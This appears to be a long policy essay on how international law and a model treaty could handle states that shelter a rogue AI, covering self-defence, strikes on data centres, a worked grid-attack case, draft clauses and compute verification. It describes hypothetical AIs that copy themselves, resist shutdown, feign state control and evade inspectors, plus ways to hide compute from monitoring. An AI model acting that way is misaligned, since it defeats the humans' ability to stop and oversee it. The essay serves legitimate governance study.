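A state may have a right to defend itself against a rogue AI, but the AI's computers are in X, which has its own right not to be bombed. The United States and some other governments say that a victim may use force on another state's territory if that state is unwilling or unable to stop the attacks. In a 2014 submission to a UN group, the United States applied this to hacking. It said that the victim must first make a reasonable effort to get the host's consent and, if the host is not itself responsible for the attack, must aim only at the attackers.

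France rejects the claim that a victim state may use force when a host state fails to act. It accepts that the host may face countermeasures or referral to the Security Council. Brazil also rejects the claim and would limit the victim to peaceful remedies. The *Tallinn Manual* reports that its experts were divided, with a majority in favour of the claim.

Counting the states that support the "unwilling or unable" test is difficult because many governments have bombed armed groups abroad without stating their legal theory. A running list in Lawfare therefore includes states that have backed the test only implicitly. Brunnée and Toope, in *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors*, argue that its mostly Western supporters have not won the consistent, widespread backing needed to change the law. Olivier Corten's *Unwilling or Unable Test* (2016) traces the idea to Israeli and American claims in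 the 1980s, which few other states supported at the time. The doctrine is best understood as a claim by several powerful states rather than as settled law.

The "unable" part of the "unwilling or unable" test is especially awkward for AI. Terranova lists a lack of resources to deal with the attackers among the signs of inability, and warns that the poorest countries would be most likely to fail such a test. She would drop "unable" and keep "unwilling". That seems sensible for a rogue AI, because hardly any government could be sure of stopping one, including the government planning the strike. A poor but willing host state can also invite help, and if it turned down every workable plan, the victim state could reasonably call it unwilling.

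"Unwilling" can also be applied too broadly. On 9 September 2025 Israel bombed Hamas officials in Doha while Qatar was mediating between Hamas and Israel. Dadkhah Aseman and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *The Unwilling or Unable Doctrine and the Doha Strike*, see little basis for calling Qatar unable to act. They warn that treating mediation as "harbouring" would make states less willing to mediate. A government that kept a rogue AI running for a week while it negotiated the surrender of hidden copies could find itself in Qatar's position, because other states might be unable to tell its talks from protection.

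### A data centre that also serves hospitals

Suppose the AI runs in a building in X whose other servers handle patient records and laboratory results for a dozen hospitals. A government that wanted to bomb the building would have to stay within the limits on self-defence and obey the law of armed conflict, which governs how both sides fight, whoever started the war.

In self-defence, force is necessary only if nothing less would stop the attack, and proportionate only if it goes no further than stopping it requires. If X's neighbours could stop the AI's attacks by disconnecting a few cables, bombing the building would not be necessary. A strike would also be hard to call necessary if the AI could carry on from copies elsewhere, unless losing the building would seriously weaken the AI.

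If the AI has not attacked yet, most governments say that an attack must at least be imminent before a state may use force in self-defence. The traditional standard comes from the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, who wrote in 1842 that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming". Australia asks instead whether the attacker is clearly committed to attacking and whether this is the victim's last chance to defend itself effectively. It argues that waiting for a cyberattack to begin makes no sense, because one can begin in a split second. The African Union calls anticipatory self-defence controversial, and France rejects force against an attack that is merely possible.

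The Australian test suits the speed of an AI, but it is hard to apply because it may be impossible to tell whether an AI is clearly committed to anything. If the AI's ability to attack were enough to justify force, other states could claim a right to bomb it, and therefore X, for as long as the AI existed.

Under the law of armed conflict, attackers must also show that the building is a military objective, meaning that it contributes effectively to military action and that destroying it would offer a definite military advantage. A data centre from which the AI guides X's missiles clearly qualifies. If X's army is not fighting and the AI is acting alone, it is less clear whose "military action" the building serves. The prevailing view is that attackers must presume a building is civilian when in doubt.

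Sharing a data centre with hospitals would not legally protect a rogue AI from attack. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, an international lawyer, told The Intercept (2026) that under the dominant view a facility's contribution to military action can make the whole facility a lawful target. The digital rights organisation SMEX argues that data centres should not be considered lawful targets. Assessments of Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 also differed. Vincent Boulanin, who studies military AI, told Euronews (2026) that the site in the Emirates was very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* concluded that too little information was public to determine whether the strikes were lawful.

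An attacker may not strike even a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States and Israel do not count damage to civilian servers inside a targeted building, while the International Committee of the Red Cross does. On both views, an attacker must count patients who would foreseeably die because hospitals lost critical services. Inconvenience, such as losing access to a bank account for a few days, does not count.

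Destroying a target brings less military advantage if the enemy can carry on elsewhere. Just Security makes this point about backed-up military data, and it applies equally to an AI with copies in ten places. Destroying one of ten copies would justify much less risk to patients than destroying the only copy.

Attackers must also take feasible precautions. They might disable the AI's servers by hacking, or cut the power to one hall. They might warn X so that the hospitals could move their systems, but the AI could then move too. X must also do what it reasonably can to keep military and civilian systems apart, as South Korea did by building a separate centre for its defence data. But even if X deliberately put the AI beside the hospital servers, the attacker would still have to weigh the expected harm to the patients.

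### A worked case: the power grid

Suppose a rogue AI cripples the power grid of X's neighbour in January. It destroys equipment that will take weeks to replace, and 30 people die in hospitals and unheated homes. Investigators trace the attack to a cluster, a large group of linked computers, in X.

The neighbour can immediately protect itself at home, for example by cutting its own network links with X. It can also expel X's diplomats or stop trade that no treaty protects. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful steps retorsion, and the neighbour can take them without proof that X has done anything wrong. It can also call for a meeting of the Security Council.

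Next, it should tell X which servers are involved, ask X to shut them down and offer to help. If X had known nothing about the AI, its duty to act would begin when it received the warning. If X agreed to let foreign engineers in, its consent would make their work lawful.

The case would be harder if an innocent host needed time and the AI seemed about to strike again. The neighbour could not punish X, because X had done nothing wrong. But the neighbour might invoke the plea of necessity, which excuses a state for breaking an obligation when that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) calls this plea narrow and contested. It is doubtful whether necessity could ever justify force.

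X refuses to shut the cluster down, although it now knows about the attack and can cut the power. The neighbour therefore has about as strong a due diligence case as possible. It may take countermeasures against X, which are acts that would normally break its obligations to X but are lawful as a way of making X comply. For example, the neighbour could suspend an aviation agreement or freeze some of X's state assets. Countermeasures must not amount to a use of force, must be proportionate to the injury and must end when X complies. Governments that deny that due diligence is binding in cyberspace would object that X has broken no rule, so the neighbour has no right to take countermeasures. Lawyers also disagree about whether the neighbour's allies may take countermeasures on its behalf.

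The neighbour's hackers may offer to switch the cluster off. Whether they need a legal excuse depends on which government one asks, as Kurosaki shows:

- France and the African Union say that any unauthorised entry into a foreign network violates sovereignty. Even looking around inside the cluster would need justifying.
- Most Western governments require damage, loss of function or interference with government work. Looking around would be lawful, but shutting the cluster down would need justifying.
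- Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position. Their lawyers would have the most freedom to approve the operation.

The hackers also have to be consistent. Many governments now say that making a system stop working can be an armed attack even if it causes no physical damage. Every armed attack is also a use of force, so if the neighbour calls switching off its grid a use of force, X can say the same about switching off its cluster. The neighbour could answer that one cluster is much smaller than a national grid.

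To use force openly, the neighbour has to show that it suffered an armed attack. Most governments would probably agree that it did, because 30 people died and equipment was destroyed. Norway says that severely damaging or disabling critical infrastructure may qualify, and Singapore includes long outages. The case would be much weaker if power had returned after six hours and nobody had died. France excludes some attacks whose effects are limited or reversible, and the Netherlands sees no consensus on whether attacks that cause no deaths or physical damage qualify.

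The AI might instead have caused 40 small blackouts over a month. France, Singapore and NATO would add up attacks from the same source or from attackers working together. Copies of an AI that never communicated with each other would be hard to fit into either category.

The neighbour's lawyers must then decide whose attack it was. If X ordered the attack or adopted it as its own afterwards, the neighbour can defend itself against X directly. If X only refused to shut the cluster down, an American lawyer would probably say that this refusal permits a strike on the cluster alone, but a French or Brazilian lawyer would say it does not. Schmitt and Pakkam find the restrictive view legally reasonable but ask how a victim could then respond effectively to the most severe attacks. If the neighbour has a right to self-defence, it can ask its allies to join in, and it must immediately report its actions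 to the Security Council.

The AI has now been quiet for three weeks. Bombing the cluster to punish the January attack would be an unlawful reprisal. The neighbour needs evidence that more attacks are coming, and X's refusal does not provide it, since X may be protecting the AI for reasons unrelated to the neighbour. Fresh intrusions into the grid's control systems would be much better evidence. Even then, the neighbour should consider hitting the cluster's power line before hitting the building.

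A government might also be wrong about the source of an attack. No treaty specifies how sure it must be before it acts. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after its crew mistook it for an attacking fighter. The United States suggested that such a mistake might not break the law, and several other governments seemed to agree. Any such allowance probably covers split-second decisions but not a strike planned over three weeks.

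If the neighbour bombs the cluster, X may shoot back. Just Security describes a long-standing objection to the American position, which is that it does not explain what happens to the host's own right of self-defence. Tsagourias answers that a lawful strike on the attackers also excuses the incidental violation of the host's sovereignty, which would leave X no armed attack to defend against. On the French view, the neighbour has used force unlawfully, and X may defend itself if the strike is grave enough. Because these views conflict, each government could go to war with legal advice that it was the victim.

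## Writing a treaty that bans helping a rogue AI

A treaty could settle some of these legal disputes in advance by listing what a government may not do for a rogue AI. No treaty or UN resolution explicitly bans helping a rogue AI, and no published proposal appears to do so either. The closest drafts are meant to stop people from building or releasing dangerous AI, and they leave large gaps once a system is loose and a government is helping it.

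### What governments have agreed so far

Governments have produced many documents about AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists, among others, the OECD's AI principles of 2019, a UNESCO recommendation of 2021, the G7's Hiroshima process of 2023 and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024. The convention was the first binding international treaty on AI, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, found in its 2026 yearbook that many talks about AI and international security were still exploratory, with diplomats agreeing on terms and identifying concerns rather than devising measures.

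The gap may also exist because researchers imagine crises in which all governments want the rogue AI gone, so no rule against helping it is needed. In one scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a rogue AI takes down critical infrastructure and causes hundreds of deaths. The "international community" then deletes every copy and treats the attack as a warning to restrict AI development.

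### The draft ban on superintelligence

The most detailed draft is the one by Scher and colleagues at MIRI. Members would promise not to build or deploy superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, the draft limits training itself:

- Members would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed.
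- For further training of models that already exist, the limit would be 10²³.
- American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve any run above 10²².

Members would also have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the level at which monitoring begins and two years to reach the forbidden level.

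Suppose X joined this agreement and then kept a rogue AI running. X would break the rules if it hid a large cluster or let the AI train a powerful successor. But if X declared the data centre and the AI ran there without training a successor, inspectors would check for forbidden training and not for who gave the AI its orders. The ban on deploying superintelligence also wouldn't cover an AI that could cripple a power grid but not destroy humanity.

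Scher and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that if an AI could already cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to use more invasive measures to control running AI as well as training it. They want to stop development before AI reaches that point, partly because it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI than to check what an existing one is doing.

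One paragraph of the draft comes close to a ban on aid. It forbids members to "assist, encourage, or share" banned research, including by funding, hosting, teaching or providing chips. The wording is broad because a company in one country might hire somebody in another to operate chips in a third. Similar wording would work well in a ban on helping a rogue AI, but this paragraph covers only research.

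The draft is stricter with countries that stay out. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines, though outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet. MIRI's *Summary* explains that members need not enforce the ban against outsiders themselves, but they must assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to enforce it. If X were an outsider, it would slowly run out of chips. But it would face the same restrictions whether or not it helped a rogue AI, so these trade rules alone would give it no reason to refuse. A member could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large clusters or make them permanently unusable.

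### The compute cap and the red lines

An older draft covers more of what a host state might do. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed that states prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10²⁴ operations. A state that kept a large rogue AI in a government data centre would probably breach this ban, because it would possess the system even if it could not control it. States would also have to prepare and regularly test plans for stopping a dangerous model from spreading, for example by cutting off customers' online access to it, which would work only while a company still controlled the model.

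Miotti also includes a duty to tell the UN Security Council about any "individual or group" suspected of developing or using highly dangerous AI, but a rogue AI might have no user to report. The possession ban has become far too broad. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, many of which anyone could download. They therefore chose to limit further training of such models rather than ban their use.

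Statements of principle are vaguer still. In March 2024, senior scientists from China and the West agreed on five red lines at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. Under the IDAIS *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, or consistently deceive its makers about any of this. Judging by the Zero Energy results, AI has probably crossed the line on cyberattacks already. The scientists wanted governments to have the means to stop dangerous models from operating, but they did not say what one government should do if another refused to stop one. They later called for incident reporting, contingency plans and an international coordinating body in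 the IDAIS *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN in September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of Nobel Prizes or the Turing Award. The campaign offers examples of red lines without endorsing any. One is a ban on developing AI that people can't immediately shut down if they lose control of it. It comes from the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 civil society document that also sets out an obligation to shut such a system down. That obligation is the closest any of these statements comes to a rule that X would break by leaving the power on, but it isn't legally binding.

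### Bans on assistance that already exist

Diplomats would not have to invent the language. Three weapons treaties and two Security Council resolutions already forbid help of various kinds.

| Text | Who may not help | What help they may not give |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | The five recognised nuclear powers | Helping a state without nuclear weapons to make or acquire them |
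| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | Every member | Helping any state, group of states or international organisation to make or acquire biological weapons |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Every member | Helping anyone, in any way, to do what the convention forbids |
| Resolution 1373 (2001) | Every state | Any support, "active or passive", for people or entities involved in terrorism |
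| Resolution 1540 (2004) | Every state | Any support for non-state actors trying to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons |

The nuclear treaty's main ban on assistance has a gap, because it covers only help from the nuclear powers. Other members promise not to seek or receive help in making nuclear weapons, but the same article does not forbid them to give it. The treaty has still had considerable success. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do, though American security guarantees and the cost of a bomb also held the number down. In the treaty's best-known failure, the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan sold uranium-enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His country, Pakistan, had never joined the treaty, but he also bought parts from companies in countries that had.

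The biological convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped bring it into force and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly behind a civilian drug-making organisation. Russia admitted the programme in 1992. The chemical convention does have inspectors, and its members have destroyed all of their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. That figure excludes any weapons that members did not declare. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the weapons it had declared, but investigators later concluded that its air force had gone on to use chemical weapons.

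Resolution 1373 changed national laws quickly. Only four states had ratified the UN convention against financing terrorism before September 2001, and more than 180 have done so since. But the resolution did not define terrorism, so each government could choose its own definition, and some wrote laws broad enough to let them jail peaceful opponents. A ban on helping rogue AI that did not define "rogue" would let governments abuse it in the same way.

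Resolution 1540 might already cover one kind of rogue AI. It defines a non-state actor as an individual or "entity" that is not acting under a state's lawful authority. If an AI trying to make a pathogen counts as an entity, every state already has a legal duty not to support it. One objection is that the Security Council was thinking of people and organisations, and nobody has tested whether the definition covers an AI. Even the word "anyone" in the chemical convention might not include a machine, so a new ban should name AI systems.

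### A model ban: defining a rogue AI

The clauses below are an illustration, not an official proposal. They adapt wording from existing bans to the problems that a state-backed AI would raise.

> *A rogue AI is a running AI system that acts to keep itself operating or to gain resources, and that no person or institution can direct and stop. A state that claims to control such a system must show that it can stop it, and is responsible for everything the system does.*

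Without the second sentence, X could claim that it controlled the AI, so that this treaty did not apply, and then deny control when asked to pay for an attack. Under the clause, claiming control would make X liable for the AI's attacks. X could try to prove its claim by switching the AI off for an hour in front of inspectors, but that would not be proof, since a rogue AI might pretend to be under X's control.

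Simpler definitions have worse problems:

| Test for a rogue AI | What it would wrongly include | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can stop every copy | Any model that people can freely download | An AI in one building that X could switch off but dares not |
| It copies itself or resists shutdown | A military system designed to survive enemy hacking | An AI that does neither because X protects it |
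| It could cause a catastrophe | The leading companies' lawful models | Many weaker agents that do great damage together |
| Its developer says it has lost control | A model whose developer wants to avoid blame | Any case in which the developer stays silent |

The model clause avoids the problem with downloadable models by referring to a running system. Someone who runs a downloaded copy on their own computer can usually turn it off, even though nobody can recall all the other copies. A treaty could also define "rogue AI" too narrowly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) reserves the term for a sophisticated, deeply entrenched system that seeks power and resists control, and uses a separate term for a swarm of weaker agents that copy themselves across many machines. That distinction is useful to emergency planners, but a treaty that adopted the narrow meaning would let X shelter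 a swarm.

A government could also misuse the label "rogue AI" against a rival's lawful AI. After the Hugging Face breach, a rival of the United States could have used a definition based on behaviour alone to call GPT-5.6 Sol a rogue AI and demand that everyone stop selling chips to OpenAI. The control test protects OpenAI, because the company could still switch the agents off. It would give less protection to a company that had taken several days to regain control, or to one whose model refused a foreign government's orders to censor its answers, since that government might sincerely believe that nobody controlled the model.

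### Who decides

> *The treaty's technical body may list a system as rogue for 30 days. A longer listing needs the votes of ten of the council's fifteen members. The state and company concerned may see the evidence and appeal.*

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets the head of its technical body make urgent changes to the training limits for 30 days. Its council would begin with only the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any decision. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, had a 15-member council of the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected countries, which would decide most matters by majority.

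The voting rule affects both kinds of mistake. As an invented example, suppose each council member has an 80% chance of voting to list a rogue system and a 30% chance of voting to list a lawful one. Political blocs, which vote the same way whatever the evidence, can change the result. In the table, a bloc is five members of the larger council or one of the two members of the smaller one.

| Votes needed | Real rogue AI listed, no bloc | Real rogue AI listed, bloc protects it | Lawful AI listed, no bloc | Lawful AI listed, bloc is hostile |
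|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 | 64% | 0% | 9% | 30% |
| 8 of 15 | 99.6% | 68% | 5% | 62% |
| 10 of 15 | 94% | 11% | 0.4% | 15% |

A simple majority works very well until members start voting with their allies, and then it is more likely than not to condemn a lawful system. Requiring ten votes makes that much less likely, but X would need only a few loyal allies to keep a real rogue AI off the list. The two-member council is useless if either member is the aiding state. No rule does well in every column, so the model clause lets technical staff act alone for a month. During that month, governments should take only reversible steps, such as suspending chip deliveries.

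The right to appeal has a precedent too. In 2008 the European Union's highest court ruled for Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen because he was on a UN terrorism list. Kadi had not been told the evidence against him. The following year, the Security Council created an independent office to review such listings. An AI company that lost its chips and bank accounts for a month might go out of business before it could win an appeal, so the treaty would also need a way to compensate it.

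### What counts as forbidden aid

> *No party shall knowingly help a rogue AI in any way, or help a state, company or person to do so. Help includes supplying computers, chips, electricity, network access, money, weapons, legal cover or information about efforts to find the AI. It also includes leaving the AI running after receiving notice of it.*

The general words come from the Chemical Weapons Convention and the list from the draft ban on research. The text uses both because X's lawyers could work around a list alone, while general words alone would leave a foreign bank or power company unsure what it had to stop doing. The last sentence deals with tolerance.

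The ban on helping others to help the AI is probably the most valuable part of the treaty. It would close the gap in existing law for a supplier such as country Y, and it would bind Y even if X had never joined. But it could also cover ordinary trade, since a country that sold X food or medicine would free up money that X could spend on the AI. The treaty should therefore exempt ordinary trade unless the seller knows that the goods are going to the AI.

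If a treaty bans only "knowingly" helping a rogue AI, officials have a reason to avoid finding out whether their country is hosting one. But if governments remove the word, they will punish countries whose servers an AI has hijacked. A formal warning from the treaty's technical body, identifying the building that houses the servers, would partly solve this by making it harder for a government to claim it didn't know.

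### The duty to report and shut down

> *A party with evidence that a rogue AI is running on its territory shall report it within 24 hours and cut its outside connections. It shall shut the AI down within seven days, or explain what prevents it and accept help.*

This goes further than the due diligence that existing law requires of host states. The deadline should run from when any public agency has the evidence, because a warning can sit in the wrong inbox, as the Medicare warning did. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of rules on interrupting AI systems, cites a similar concern about American states, raised by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena in July 2026. They argued that incident-reporting laws might leave the information with state agencies that have little authority and too few experts to respond to a serious loss of control. Reports under the treaty should therefore go to an office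 that can order a shutdown.

A deadline for switching off the AI could do harm if the AI was running part of a hospital system, or if the shutdown destroyed evidence of where its other copies were. This is why the clause puts the AI's outside connections first. A state might also hide an escape to avoid embarrassment. The treaty could make this less tempting by promising that states that report promptly will keep their access to chips, even if the AI came from one of their own laboratories.

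### Exceptions for study and negotiation

> *A party may keep a copy of a rogue AI for study at a declared site, on no more than 16 H100-class chips, with no outside network and with foreign observers present. A party may negotiate with a rogue AI, and may leave running what it already has for up to 14 days, if it tells the technical body first.*

Researchers would need to study a captured AI to learn how it escaped and how to recognise its copies. But X could claim that the data centre was a research laboratory, much as the Soviet Union hid its weapons work behind drug research. The chemical convention handles this problem by limiting each member to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medicine and protection. A limit on chips would serve the same purpose. Sixteen H100s, for example, have about 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to run a model with roughly a trillion parameters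 at one byte each. Researchers could run one large model on them, but not the thousands of copies that a rogue AI might try to run. The limit would have to fall as chips and software improved.

The exception for negotiation matters because a broad ban on support can make peacemaking a crime. In 2010 the US Supreme Court upheld a law under which Americans could go to prison for teaching a listed terrorist group how to use international law to resolve disputes peacefully. The Security Council did not adopt a standing exemption for humanitarian aid across its asset freezes until December 2022, and governments facing a rogue AI could not wait that long for permission to negotiate.

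X might use the 14 days to let the AI copy itself elsewhere, or announce new talks every two weeks. The technical body should be able to refuse a second period, and the AI should get no extra chips or power while it negotiates. Leaving an AI running in exchange for the locations of its hidden copies would still be help in the ordinary sense of the word, but a treaty that banned it would make some surrenders impossible.

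### Duties on companies

> *Each party shall require companies that rent out large amounts of compute, sell advanced chips or transfer money to check who their customers are, report signs of a rogue AI and cut off any system on the list.*

Khan's suppliers show why a ban that covers only governments would leave gaps. Companies own most of the hardware a rogue AI would want, and some would have a reason to stay quiet, like the cloud company in Ånestrand's story that sold access to escaped copies. The supply of new chips is the easiest part to check. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the main processors for the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

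Customer checks are less reliable. An AI with a stolen identity and a good credit record would look like any other start-up, and it could divide its orders among many small cloud companies. If companies faced severe penalties for serving such an AI by mistake, they might refuse customers from poor or unpopular countries.

The treaty could require network operators to block a listed system abroad. China already has a similar rule for generative AI. If a service from outside mainland China breaks Chinese rules, the internet regulator notifies other authorities to take "technical and other necessary measures". *The Law of Stop* describes this as unusual among the rules it examined, because it directs one body to enlist others. The same power could let a government block a lawful foreign chatbot and call it a safety measure, so the duty should apply only to systems on the treaty's list.

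### The case against a ban

Some people who fear a rogue AI might still oppose a treaty like this because it would commit every member to shutting the AI down whatever it did, which would take away the AI's reason for restraint. Officials in X, the state aiding the AI, may also prefer to keep going once they have broken the treaty, since admitting it might bring penalties. The exception for negotiation helps with both problems, but the AI would know that governments had written it for their own convenience. An amnesty for a state that cuts off the AI within a fixed time might be more persuasive to X, but it would also let X help the AI for a while without penalty.

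The ban would also probably bind mainly the governments that least need it. Signing a treaty will not stop a ruler willing to bet the country on a rogue AI, and such a ruler may never sign. This objection is strong if the treaty is meant to change X's mind, but weaker if it is meant to isolate X. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could deny X most of the advanced chips and chip-making machines it would need, as long as China did not supply them instead. Taiwan can't join most treaties, but it has said it considers itself bound by the principles of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it accepts inspections.

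The most serious objection is that a ban could become an excuse for war. In 2003 the United States and Britain justified invading Iraq partly by Iraq's failure to obey Security Council resolutions on disarmament, and then found no stockpiles of the weapons they had described. A finding that X was sheltering a rogue AI could serve the same purpose, and it would be harder to disprove because software is easier to hide than a missile. The model ban should therefore state that nothing in it authorises force. This would not stop a government that had decided to attack, but that government could not claim that every member had agreed in advance. Scher and colleagues disagree and would permit limited military action as a last resort.

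These objections are good reasons to keep the ban narrow. The duties to report an escaped AI and to stop supplying it would be useful even if X never joined, and they create little danger of war. A power to declare another country's AI rogue is much riskier, and governments should probably accept it only with the time limits and appeals described above.

### How fast such rules move

The latest talks on autonomous weapons suggest that an ordinary treaty would take many years. Before a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating limits on weapons that can kill without human control. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

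The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding deal in 2026. The talks took place under a weapons convention whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them could block the result. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told reporters that diplomats are "very slow", and Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained that states had agreed only to keep talking "for the 14th year".

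A ban on helping a rogue AI may be easier to negotiate than rules on autonomous weapons, since no army openly wants a rogue AI. But the countries that resisted those rules would worry that a loose definition of rogue AI might cover their own autonomous weapons, and a forum that works by consensus would let a state that is helping a rogue AI veto the ban.

Governments have moved much faster after a shock. The Security Council adopted resolution 1373 only 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and resolution 1540 less than three months after Khan confessed on Pakistani television. Both resolutions bound every country at once. In its haste, the Council left terrorism undefined in resolution 1373. To avoid repeating this, diplomats could agree now on a definition of rogue AI and a list of forbidden aid, and keep the text ready in case the five permanent members become frightened enough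 to vote for it.

A group of willing countries could also agree to a ban without waiting for the rest. Canada invited governments to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel mines in October 1996, and 122 countries signed it 14 months later without the United States, Russia or China. A treaty on rogue AI made this way would leave out the countries with the most compute, unless the United States and China made a matching promise. The path in MIRI's *Summary* begins with a joint American and Chinese commitment not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments could add a sentence promising not to shelter or supply an AI that nobody controls. That promise would need no inspectors or new organisation.

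## Getting states to join the ban and keep to it

A state could promise not to shelter a rogue AI and then secretly leave one running. Other states would need a way to find it, and the state that made the promise would need reasons to keep it even if it expected not to be caught. Researchers have mostly studied how to detect secret training projects. Secret help for a rogue AI could be harder to detect, because running an AI usually takes far less hardware than training it.

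### How inspectors could look for hidden aid

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the control of AI hardware into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding chips their owners have hidden, and making sure that chips in known buildings do nothing forbidden. A state could help a rogue AI by blocking any one of these tasks.

New chips are the easiest to control. Their makers depend on TSMC, ASML and the only three firms that produce high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre and notice if a shipment failed to arrive. X could avoid this by supplying the AI with chips that X had bought before tracking began. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that hundreds of thousands or even millions have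 no known owner. Aaron Scher of MIRI guesses that chips equivalent to 10,000 to 500,000 Nvidia H100s would stay hidden even under a strict agreement, though the number should shrink as they wear out.

Future chips could also report where they are by exchanging signals with servers around the world. A very quick reply would prove that a chip was near a particular server. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies the main weakness as the secret key that each chip uses to identify itself. If X's engineers extracted the key, they could make a device in a declared data centre answer for a chip in a hidden one.

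Inspectors who visit a data centre can count its chips, install cameras and compare the building with its plans. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests borrowing this last check from nuclear inspections to find hidden rooms. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also provides for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. X could hardly move thousands of chips past them, but the AI could copy itself elsewhere and wipe its servers in much less than a day.

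X might do better to keep the AI in a declared data centre among ordinary customers, where inspectors would mostly look for forbidden training. One promising way to prevent such training is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips, so that the groups can't train a large model together but can still run models for users. A rogue AI could keep running under that limit. To find it, inspectors would need customer records and access to the software, which X could refuse to provide on grounds of commercial or military secrecy.

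The largest hidden sites are detectable because they use so much power. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites using about 10 megawatts or more, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find, that finding sites with 1,000 is uncertain, and that finding sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. X could try to hide the AI by dividing it among small sites or putting it inside a factory that already used a lot of electricity.

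X could also hide a large cluster underground or in the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a secret underwater site with 100,000 H100s is technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions. Underwater microphones and robotic submarines might find it. A site in a mine would be much easier to maintain, and X could pass off the construction as mining work.

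Network monitoring could reveal an AI that was attacking other countries, because its traffic has to leave X. But the AI could route that traffic through hijacked computers abroad, and encryption would make much of it look like any cloud customer's. An AI that was designing weapons for X might hardly need the outside internet.

Intelligence agencies could look for evidence of who was paying for the site and which ministers knew about it. They have helped nuclear inspectors this way, for example by passing on satellite images and documents about Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment. But X would try to confine the secret to a few people who never discussed it electronically.

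Whistleblowers may be the best hope of exposing a state that merely tolerates a rogue AI. Tolerance requires no construction or purchases. It perhaps takes only an order to leave a building's power on, which a technician might know about. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids retaliation against whistleblowers and offers them and their families asylum. It does not promise them money, partly because governments might see this as paying their citizens to betray them. X could make leaks less likely by staffing the site with loyal soldiers and not letting their families travel.

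These methods would do little to reveal an AI fighting as X's ally from inside X's weapons. X's generals would not let foreign inspectors open their missiles to see what was choosing the targets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that governments could learn to check data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that detailed rules for AI in weapons face severe political obstacles.

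### How long detection might take

If inspectors have a 30% chance each year of finding a hidden cluster, the chance that they miss it three years running is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. They therefore have about a 66% chance of finding it within three years. The right-hand column below assumes that the AI doubles its compute every six months.

| Years since the cluster began running | Chance that inspectors have found it | Growth in the AI's compute |
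|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 4-fold |
| 2 | 51% | 16-fold |
| 3 | 66% | 64-fold |
| 5 | 83% | 1,024-fold |

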